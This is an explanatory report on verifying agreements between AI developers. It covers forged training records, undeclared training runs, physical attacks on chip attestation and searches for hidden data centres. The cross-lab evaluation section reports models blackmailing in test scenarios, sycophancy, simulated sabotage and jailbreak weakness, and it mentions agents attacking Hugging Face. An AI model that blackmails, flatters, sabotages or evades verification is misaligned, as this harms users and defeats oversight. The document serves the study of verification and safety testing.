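The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that 1% of the segments are false. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens when the limit is 2 trillion, and wants to hide this with a false training history. It could carry out an honest run up to the limit, then claim that the last segment turned that model into the larger run's model. Only one segment in 10,000 would be false, and 300 random checks would find it about 3% of the time. The verifier should therefore also check the segments in which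 the weights changed most. The developer could try to evade this check by spreading the jump over many segments, either making each false step small enough to pass for rounding error or choosing data that would produce it.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed checks of this kind in 2021, calling them proof-of-learning. They designed them for ownership disputes, in which a company has to show that it trained a model and didn't steal it. Their verifier checked the largest updates. Other researchers soon found ways to forge the records with much less computation than honest training requires.

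In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud extended the idea to proof of training data, which is meant to show what data produced a model. They had the developer fix its random seed in a way the verifier could check, so that the developer couldn't search for a convenient one. They also checked how well each checkpoint fit the data that supposedly came just before it. A model fits examples unusually well just after training on them, so if the checkpoint doesn't, the record is probably false. Their tests caught the forgeries known at the time. A small amount of undeclared data is harder to catch because it affects few segments of the training run.

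Nobody has shown that the method can withstand a determined state or a leading developer. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem. They would use the method alongside sensors and other evidence.

### Who re-runs the sample?

A verifier that repeats a segment of training needs the code, the data and a nearly complete model. If the verifier is a rival, the developer has given that rival everything the cryptography was supposed to protect.

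One answer is a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure, which seems more manageable, but a small cluster is slow. Rerunning a 3% sample of a 90-day training run would take 2.7 days on the original cluster, but 270 days on a cluster one hundredth the size. The partner would get the result long after the model had gone on sale. To get it sooner, the partner could check fewer segments, accept a larger cluster, or start checking during training.

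The developer could also re-run the chosen segments itself and give a zero-knowledge proof for those alone. At a 70-fold overhead, proving 3% of a run would take a little over twice as much compute as the whole run. That is still a lot, but it is the first figure for training that isn't absurd, and it would fall as the proofs improve. The estimate optimistically assumes that training segments are no harder to prove than inference. Trusted execution environments, the sealed parts of chips, might do the same job with far less compute for partners willing to trust the hardware.

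### Comparing warheads in the dark

Arms inspectors face a similar problem. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle a thousand warheads, inspectors need to know that the warheads they are shown are real. But the state can't let them look inside, because the design is secret.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston devised their marble example to explain a way to check warheads without revealing their design. The inspectors first obtain a reference warhead by picking one at random from a missile in service, where a state would be unlikely to keep a dummy. A beam of neutrons passing through a warhead leaves a pattern on a set of detectors. That pattern would reveal the design, so the host privately loads two sets of detectors beforehand with the exact opposite of the pattern it expects. The inspectors then decide which set goes behind the reference and which behind the object under test. If the objects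 match, the beam's pattern cancels the loaded one and every detector shows the same total, like the buckets with 100 marbles. If the object is a fake, a pattern appears. The host can't load the detectors to suit the fake, because it doesn't know which set will go behind it.

A Princeton team tested the principle in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. Clifton hoped this sort of proof about physical objects might close the gap between a robot's program and the button it presses.

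The warhead inspection scheme succeeds partly because inspectors only need to establish that one warhead is the same as another, without understanding how it works. AI developers face a similar problem when they prove that the model in service is the one that passed a test. An agreement about what a model might do is harder to verify, because there is no reference model for "safe" to compare it with.

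In 2018, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, surveyed how new cryptography might affect society in the long run. He argued that it could make verifying agreements much less intrusive. Parties often reject inspection because inspectors learn more than the agreement requires, and a cryptographic proof could in principle give inspectors only the fact they need. If so, some agreements that states now rule out would become possible. This argument bears directly on the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

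Garfinkel had doubts about it too. The techniques were very inefficient, and he was unsure that they would become practical for large problems. He also stressed that cryptography works on data, while most agreements are about the physical world. A proof that a power meter's readings stayed below a limit is worthless if someone has tampered with the meter. FlashProve has weakened the objection about inefficiency, at least for inference, but not the one about the physical world.

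### The run nobody declared

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips. It uses 12,000 for a training run that it declares, commits to and proves in every detail, and 8,000 for another run that it never mentions. All the proofs are valid, because every statement in them is true. Re-running a sample of the declared segments won't reveal the second run, however many are checked, because all of them are accurate.

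Better mathematics can't fix this, because a proof covers only the statement the developer chose to make. Song notes that even a proof of inference shows only that the developer holds a valid record of a computation, not which machine did what. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks.

Cryptography therefore suits some promises much better than others. It could help verify that the model serving customers is the one that passed an agreed test, and might do so for the leading models within a few years. It can do very little to verify a promise to pause. At most, it can establish how much computing the declared work needed, so that partners can subtract this from the total, but somebody still has to count the chips to learn that total.

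## Can hardware and inspections show that nothing is hidden?

Partners that agree to pause need to know how many chips each developer has and what those chips are doing. Engineers have proposed checking this with features built into the chips, devices attached to them, and help from the people who work around them. Most of these methods cover only machines the partners already know about, so a pause would be hard to check even if every method worked.

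### How a chip reports its software

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that keeps its contents hidden from the machine's owner. It encrypts what it stores in memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature under the name Confidential Computing. With remote attestation, an outsider can check what a distant machine is running:

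1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and vouches for a matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it. The result is the measurement.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with its secret key.
5. The verifier uses the public key to check that a genuine chip made the signature, then compares the measurement with the hash of software it has already reviewed.

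The random number prevents the owner from reusing a statement the chip signed earlier. A stricter feature, secure boot, blocks any system software that an agreed authority hasn't approved. System software controls what the chip does after it starts up, so the approved version could, for example, keep a log that the owner can't switch off.

This would largely settle which code is running without a visit to the machine, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. That trust is harder to establish when a developer designs its own chips, as Google does. A rival would have little reason to rely on a Google chip to identify Google's software correctly unless outsiders had examined how the company designed and made the chip.

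Two parties can also use the environment to run an agreed program on their combined secret data. Each encrypts its data so that only that program, running on particular hardware, can read it, and the chip's signature confirms that the program produced the result. An inspector could then run secret test questions on a developer's secret weights without either party seeing the other's files. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

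### The same-model check

Scher and Thiergart describe how attestation could show that a developer is using the model that passed a test. The test environment hashes the weights and the code that runs them, and the chip signs the hash. Machines that serve customers do the same, and the inspector compares the signed hashes. To connect the model to its training, the inspector re-runs part of the training and checks that the hash of the weights at the end of the verified run matches the signed hash of the weights.

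If the hashes match, the declared training run, the safety test and the public service all involved the same model. The check keeps the weights private and needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Even a small correction changes the whole hash, so an inspector comparing hashes can't tell a slightly corrected model from a completely different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure audit trail that records every change, so an inspector could check whether the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Partners would have to agree on how large a change requires a new test.

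The hashed code should also include the model's filters and standing instructions. Ordinary customers would need to receive signed statements too. Otherwise, the developer could run the approved model only for inspectors.

### When the developer owns the machine

Trusted execution environments became popular mainly to reassure customers who rent computers from a cloud company. These customers worry about a rogue administrator, and the cloud company usually wants the protection to work. In an agreement between AI developers, the party under inspection owns the machine and may want the protection to fail. It can open the case, attach probes to the wires between processor and memory, and practise on spare chips for months. If its engineers extract the secret key from a single chip, they can sign any statement as if it came from that chip.

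In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke attestation on current chips. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to resist such attacks. Scher and Thiergart had already pointed out that Nvidia didn't design its version of attestation to withstand advanced physical attacks.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the next generation of chips will be much more secure. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules, although it had a high security certification. Manufacturers compete on speed, and stronger security can slow a chip or delay its release. They usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after they sell it. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

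One remedy is to guard the machine from outside. Inspectors can install cameras, put tamper-evident seals on the servers and open a random sample of them. They still have to visit the site, though less often than without attestation.

A more ambitious remedy is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In one version, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The secure processor could count the AI chip's operations, save samples of its memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The secure processor can be much slower than the AI chip, so engineers can keep its design simple and let both sides examine it. They could also add the device to existing chips.

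Partners could update a FlexHEG's rules after an agreement changes. But if one party controlled the updates, it could shut down a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce this danger but slow enforcement.

### Chip logs, training records and a chip register

Many current proposals build on a scheme from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which was meant to detect large training runs that break agreed rules. It has three parts:

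- Software built into each AI chip occasionally logs the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that doesn't reveal them.
- The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights. When an inspector finds a logged set of weights, the developer must produce the run it came from, and the two sides check the record by re-running a sample.
- Countries that produce chips track them through the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock.

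The developer has to account for whatever the inspectors find in a chip's log. If the developer has no record that explains a set of weights, it has probably carried out an undeclared run.

If every chip is on a register, inspectors need to examine only a few. Take the developer with 20,000 chips that declared a run on 12,000 and used the other 8,000 for a secret one. A random sample of ten from all 20,000 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one chip from the secret run. But if the 8,000 aren't on the register, inspectors could examine every registered chip and find nothing. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the third part.

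Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. The scheme doesn't cover small training runs and deliberately excludes personal computers. It also can't stop someone from copying a forbidden model after training and using it on ordinary graphics cards.

### Six layers of verification

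In a working paper for RAND, Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions. Did the declared work happen as the developer says? Does that work follow the rules? Are the known data centres doing anything else? Are there any unknown ones? They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to answer all four. The table shows how each layer would deal with undeclared work.

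| Layer | At known data centres | Against hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Chips stop working without approval |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | Sealed servers stop working without approval |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work | Inspectors trace chips from factory to destruction |
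| Whistleblower schemes | Staff report undeclared work | Staff report undeclared sites |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Inspectors question builders and suppliers as well |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence of breaches | Agencies look for secret sites |

A network tap copies a random sample of the data that servers send each other. The verifier then checks whether the declared work would have produced that traffic. Engineers could fit some taps to existing equipment. The most thorough taps, however, would capture everything that passes between individual chips, and installing them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. The verifier also can't interpret encrypted traffic without the key.

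*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only the traffic that enters and leaves the data centre. A device hashes and timestamps all of it, and the developer must later show that its declared work matches the hashes. The verifier doesn't have to read the traffic as it passes. A secret training run would be hard to use without eventually sending something out, such as the finished weights or the model's answers. The proposal does not include a way to find undeclared data centres.

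Sensors provide less precise evidence. If a developer is doing secret work, its declared work may seem unnecessarily slow, or its chips may use more power than the declared work needs. But honest developers can produce the same signs. Scher and Thiergart explain that developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. A dishonest developer could claim to have repeated calculations but use the extra operations for something else. The verifier would have to examine the training code to tell the difference.

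Tamper-resistant enclosures protect the taps and sensors from interference. Enclosures fitted with a lock could also disable servers that somebody has moved to a secret site. The lock would work only on servers the verifier had handled, so someone would still have to find the chips sold before the scheme began.

### Slowing the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about a simpler method, dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips and allowing very little data to pass between them. A pod that answers customers' questions sends out mostly text. Pods that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to the weights, which takes far more bandwidth. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

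Suppose each pod can send one megabyte per second, enough for about 250,000 tokens of text at four bytes each. For a model with 100 billion weights, an update at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to send. If a training run needed 10,000 such exchanges, they would take 63 years.

This limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train models with less communication. If the pods could work alone for 500 steps at a time, they would need to exchange updates only 20 times, which would take about 46 days. Compressing the updates would shorten that time further. Partners could lower the limit, but that might break permitted services that handle images or video.

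### Relying on people

Whistleblower schemes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has declared, because someone who doesn't know about a false declaration can't report it. They also recommend regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers. Attending a private meeting doesn't draw attention if everybody has one. A scheme could offer anonymity and financial rewards, but limit reports to breaches of the agreement so that rivals don't learn trade secrets.

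Large AI projects have involved many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret team would probably be smaller, but the people who build and maintain data centres would also be potential witnesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests interviewing cooling technicians and hardware suppliers as well as researchers. It also proposes sting operations to catch people who trade in unmonitored chips or try to set up secret clusters.

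Using several layers makes cheating riskier. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a breach, and they fail independently, the breach has only a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. But layers often fail for the same reason. For example, power meters and network taps both miss an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will target whichever of the four questions is hardest for the verifier to answer, so adding a fourth way to monitor known machines does little good if the weak point is the search for unknown ones.

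### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce each method. The ratings in the table are for technical feasibility. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some innovation was needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year.

| Method | Time needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
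| Register of chip owners and locations | under 1 year | high |
| Counting chips at data centres | under 1 year | high |
| Slow links between pods | under 1 year | high |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | under 2 years | high |
| Chips that reveal tampering | 1–5 years | high |
| Locating chips by timed signals | 2–4 years | high |
| Same-model check in a trusted execution environment | 1–4 years | medium |
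| FlexHEGs that monitor a chip's work | 2–5 years | medium |

These estimates date from November 2024 and assume that governments around the world have the kind of political will that the United States had after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Without an effort on that scale, readers can't add the figures to 2024 to work out when a system will be ready. The estimates also assume that governments can easily find the thousands of people needed to put the methods into practice.

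Baker and colleagues gave no dates, but they thought whistleblower schemes and other methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They thought a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Their paper lists $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s. Funders expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on related hardware in 2025.

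### Chips that nobody declared

Undeclared computing is the central problem for an agreement to pause. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into controlling the chips that partners know about, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. It reviews eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus mostly on known chips, which partners can turn off as a last resort. The paper argues that enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden chips.

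A chip register should catch the simplest deception. If the manufacturer's sales records show that a developer bought 20,000 chips and the developer declares 12,000, its partners can ask about the other 8,000 without first finding where they are kept. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites and check serial numbers against the register. A developer determined to evade these checks would buy through other companies, rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones.

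The register also has to track chips until they are destroyed. Otherwise, a developer with 200,000 chips could falsely report 5% of them as broken each year and use those 10,000 chips elsewhere.

New chips are relatively easy to track. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is currently infeasible. If partners tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement.

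But many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so hiding them all in one place would be hard, though hiding 1% of them would be much easier.

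A partner can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has located the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. A chip can also report its own location by replying to a signal from a trusted server, which times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This check fails if someone has extracted the chip's secret key, because a different computer near the server can then answer for it.

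### How small a data centre can stay hidden

Data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so their cooling equipment can reveal them. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, even though the chips would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

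In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four that used less. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find largely on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They say the estimate applies only to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. They think partners can't completely rule out even a hidden site with 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult to conceal.

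Electricity records have similar limits. Most offices use less power at night, while a data centre's use hardly changes, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some using as much as 500 megawatts. A power company might notice a steady load of 10 megawatts without knowing what caused it.

Inspectors could visit suspicious sites, but there may be too many small ones to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. The estimate covers only buildings whose owners call them data centres. If there are 20,000, twenty teams that each visited one every working day would need about four years to inspect them all.

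### When smaller training runs are enough

Whether a small hidden site matters depends on how much computation the agreement allows for training a model. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a strict limit. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty, 10²⁵ in another proposal, and 10²⁷ in the other two. The table shows roughly how long a hidden cluster of H100s would need to reach each limit, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

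| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Partners can police a high limit much more easily than a low one. A site too small for satellites to recognise would take more than eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a thousand chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, probably without being seen. This is probably why the draft treaty would start monitoring at clusters as small as 16 H100s.

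As algorithms improve, a smaller training run can produce the same abilities, which puts pressure on partners to lower the limit. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips running for 9.5 months, and better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three every year. After about two years, 10,000 chips could train it in the same time, and after about four years, 1,000 could. A hidden stock of old chips would become more dangerous even if nobody added to it.

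Better hardware also makes data centres harder to detect. Satellite images reveal a data centre by its cooling equipment, but newer chips do more work for the same amount of heat. Training methods that need less communication would let a developer spread a run over many small, inconspicuous sites. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

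Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that society has time to prepare defences before others can build the same thing. They don't expect it to prevent a particular ability from spreading indefinitely. An agreement to slow down for two years may be verifiable even if a permanent ban isn't.

### Agreements between firms and between states

A government has the most power over developers in its own territory. It can require them to keep records, send inspectors into their buildings, and fine or prosecute them if they lie. It can also order chip sellers and cloud companies to provide information about their customers. Shavit notes that companies already have to keep financial records so that regulators can check whether they followed the law.

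No authority can compel a major power in the same way. States admit inspectors because they want the same access in return, as when Russia allowed American inspectors to examine its missiles under the START treaties. If a state refuses, the others can treat the refusal as evidence of a breach, impose sanctions or leave the agreement. They can also keep using their intelligence agencies, which don't need the other side's permission.

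Companies in a private pact would have only the access they had promised each other by contract. A developer could sue a partner that refused an inspection, but the case might take longer than the training run at issue. A court might decline to enforce the contract if it found that the pact broke antitrust law.

Even so, a private pact could use parts of most layers. The companies could attest to their software, install taps and sensors, and let inspectors interview staff. They could let employees report breaches of the pact despite their confidentiality agreements. They could ask Nvidia to confirm their purchases to an auditor, and buy commercial satellite images. Many developers rent computing power, so cloud companies would have to agree to some of these measures.

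Developers in the pact would not have access to national intelligence or the power to track every chip from the factory. They could not inspect a company that stayed outside the pact, or find out whether a partner was secretly using another firm's chips if both kept quiet.

Private companies also have fewer ways to cheat than states. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for cases in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers might all collude to deceive the verifier. Two American developers that buy their chips from the same independent manufacturer could reasonably trust much of what it told them. A company can't arrest whistleblowers or close its airspace. Simple measures such as sales records, attestation and whistleblower schemes might therefore work quite well between companies, even if they would not be enough between the United States and China.

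The two kinds of agreement could be combined. Governments could require chip sellers to keep a register and cloud companies to report large customers, while developers could agree among themselves on the more detailed checks. But if the US and China each did this at home, they would still need to check each other's enforcement, a problem Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

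## Can a third party look at the model in a rival's place?

A developer that won't show its code and weights to a rival might show them to a third party, who would tell the rival only whether the developer has kept the agreement. If six companies each showed their files to the other five, there would be 30 disclosures, but with one third party there would be only six. The third party would know the secrets of all six companies, though, so it would need better security than any of them.

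A third-party inspector also gives a dishonest developer a second way to cheat. The developer can fool the inspector, as it might have fooled the rival, or it can pressure an inspector who depends on it for access, money or future work. A rival inspecting the model itself would have the opposite bias, since it gains if its competitor looks guilty. The developer has to trust the inspector to keep its secrets, and the rival has to trust the inspector to report what it finds.

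### Government testers

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the following year. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and the two bodies have tested some models together. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

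A government can employ people with security clearances, who can write test questions about nuclear or biological weapons that a private evaluator couldn't. It also doesn't depend on the developer for fees. Two American companies might both trust the American government's findings, but a Chinese company probably wouldn't, because that government wants American companies to stay ahead. The 2024 agreements were voluntary and dealt with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Neither company asked the institute to tell the other whether it had kept a promise.

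### A copy in escrow

Software companies have long used escrow to protect customers who depend on a supplier's program. A neutral agent holds a copy of the source code and releases it if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. AI developers could deposit model weights in the same way, though the leading ones don't appear to have tried this with each other.

A published cryptographic commitment binds the developer to a specific set of weights, but the developer can later refuse to open it or claim to have lost the file. An escrow agent with its own copy can still check the weights in either case. The agent could also run the statistical tests that compare an online service with a trusted copy of the weights, and tell the rival only whether they match.

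The developer could encrypt the deposit and split the key among five trustees, so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it. If thieves have a 5% chance of getting each trustee's part, independently of the others, they have about a 0.12% chance of getting at least three. But whenever the trustees combine their parts to run a test, one machine again holds the complete weights and needs protection.

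Escrow could also serve as a penalty. If inspectors caught a developer cheating, the escrow agent would hand that developer's weights to the partner. The penalty would grow with the value of the model, which helps when the gain from cheating is large. However, it would give the partner a reason to make false accusations, and it would put a second copy of a possibly dangerous model into use.

### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

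Evaluators often need to keep their tests secret from developers, because questions about weapons may be classified and a developer that saw any test in advance could train its model to pass. One solution is to run the test in a trusted execution environment that releases only the score, as in the British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Secure multiparty computation does the same job without a trusted chip. Each party splits its secret numbers into parts that look random. Suppose all sums use only the remainder after division by 100, the developer's secret is 7 and the evaluator's is 5:

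1. The developer splits 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, and sends 45 to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator splits 5 into 81 and 24, which add up to 105, and sends 81 to the developer.
3. The developer adds 62 and 81 and gets 43. The evaluator adds 45 and 24 and gets 69.
4. They add 43 and 69 and get 112, which leaves 12, the sum of the two secrets.

Neither party learns anything from the part it receives. Multiplication requires the parties to exchange extra messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, so the method is far too slow for long tests of the leading models.

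Whichever method the parties use, the result can still reveal secrets. In the example, each party can subtract its own number from 12. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information about a model, and a score out of 1,000 about ten. Full answers reveal much more, and the evaluator could train another model on them. But an evaluator who sees only a score can't follow up on a strange reply, so private testing suits fixed lists of questions better than an open-ended search for hidden behaviour.

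### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an intermediary. Each used the other's API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model. They tested only models already on sale, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the tests could run. Neither received the other's weights or code.

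*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A Claude model played users in invented situations, starting from 250 written prompts. A second copy of Claude scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, usually without information identifying the model it was judging.

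Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and often complied when simply asked directly. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In separate scenarios where models had an incentive to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

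OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's request, slightly better than o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up.

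A rival can evidently produce misleading results without meaning to, and both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its text-based tools in about 6% of conversations. Claude models were more successful at simulated sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions gave Claude an advantage because it replayed attacks that people had designed against OpenAI's models.

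The companies exchanged results before publishing them on August 27, to avoid major misunderstandings. Each admitted that the other's models did better on some tests. Those admissions are more believable than the criticisms, because a company gains little by praising a competitor. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of their safety work, because the exercises take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. Publishing the tests would let more people use them.

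On August 1, after the tests but before the reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic objected to OpenAI engineers using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that it had used its access for safety improvements and industry-standard benchmarking.

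The two events appear to be separate. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, the ban affected a different team at OpenAI, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the events unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on Anthropic's report, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. But the ban shows how hard it is to confine a rival to safety work, because the same answers could serve a safety team and a product team equally well. *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to its Claude models* (Ha, 2025) reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools that compared it with OpenAI's models on coding, writing and safety.

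### The draft contract of 2026

On September 21, 2026, The Information reported that the two companies had worked on a legally binding contract for more tests of this kind, which would bar them from keeping each other's data. News organisations that repeated the story disagree about the contract's status. SBS reported that lawyers were completing it early in the year, and that one person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Mint and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describe the negotiations as still under way. Both companies declined to comment.

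All three accounts rely on The Information, so comparing them can't settle the question. Neither company appears to have announced a signed contract by December. They did negotiate a draft, which covered less than an inspection of code or weights would.

The ban on keeping data would make it harder for a tester to copy the other model by training on its answers. But if the ban covers the answers, a tester that found something alarming would have no transcript to prove it. A third party could hold the transcripts for both sides.

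Elon Musk proposed in September that competing companies review each other's models before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's alternative of putting independent evaluators inside each company.

### What the Frontier Model Forum passes on

The leading American developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they set up in July 2023. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

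- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as new jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks

The list does not include code, weights or records of training runs. Sharing is voluntary and confined to members. A company could use the agreement to warn the others that its new model has a dangerous ability, which is useful. But each company decides what to report and the forum has announced no inspections, so a member could hide a training run by not mentioning it.

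### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could see much more. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Altman made the same promise that day. Six days later, more than 100 researchers signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees and to control their own reports. Under their conditions, companies could redact secrets for a limited time, but could not pay evaluators according to their findings or retaliate against them. Evaluators would also need funding that continued after an unwelcome report.

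According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI then published its own principles, which include time to fix problems before an evaluator reveals them. The accord that companies signed at the White House on September 29 encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but does not specify how the auditor should work or what it should see.

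The companies were more cautious in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. People familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

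The companies' fear is reasonable, since good ideas in AI are often short enough to remember. But the information companies want to protect overlaps with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer with that power could remove the evidence for a finding while leaving the finding in the report.

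Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want the power to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

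A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that some of the evidence, such as details of its computing and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish. A partner in a pacing agreement would need conclusions about those details, and an evaluator could supply the conclusions without revealing the figures.

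Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. The choice of Accenture seems hard to reconcile with the open letter, whose signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture had announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

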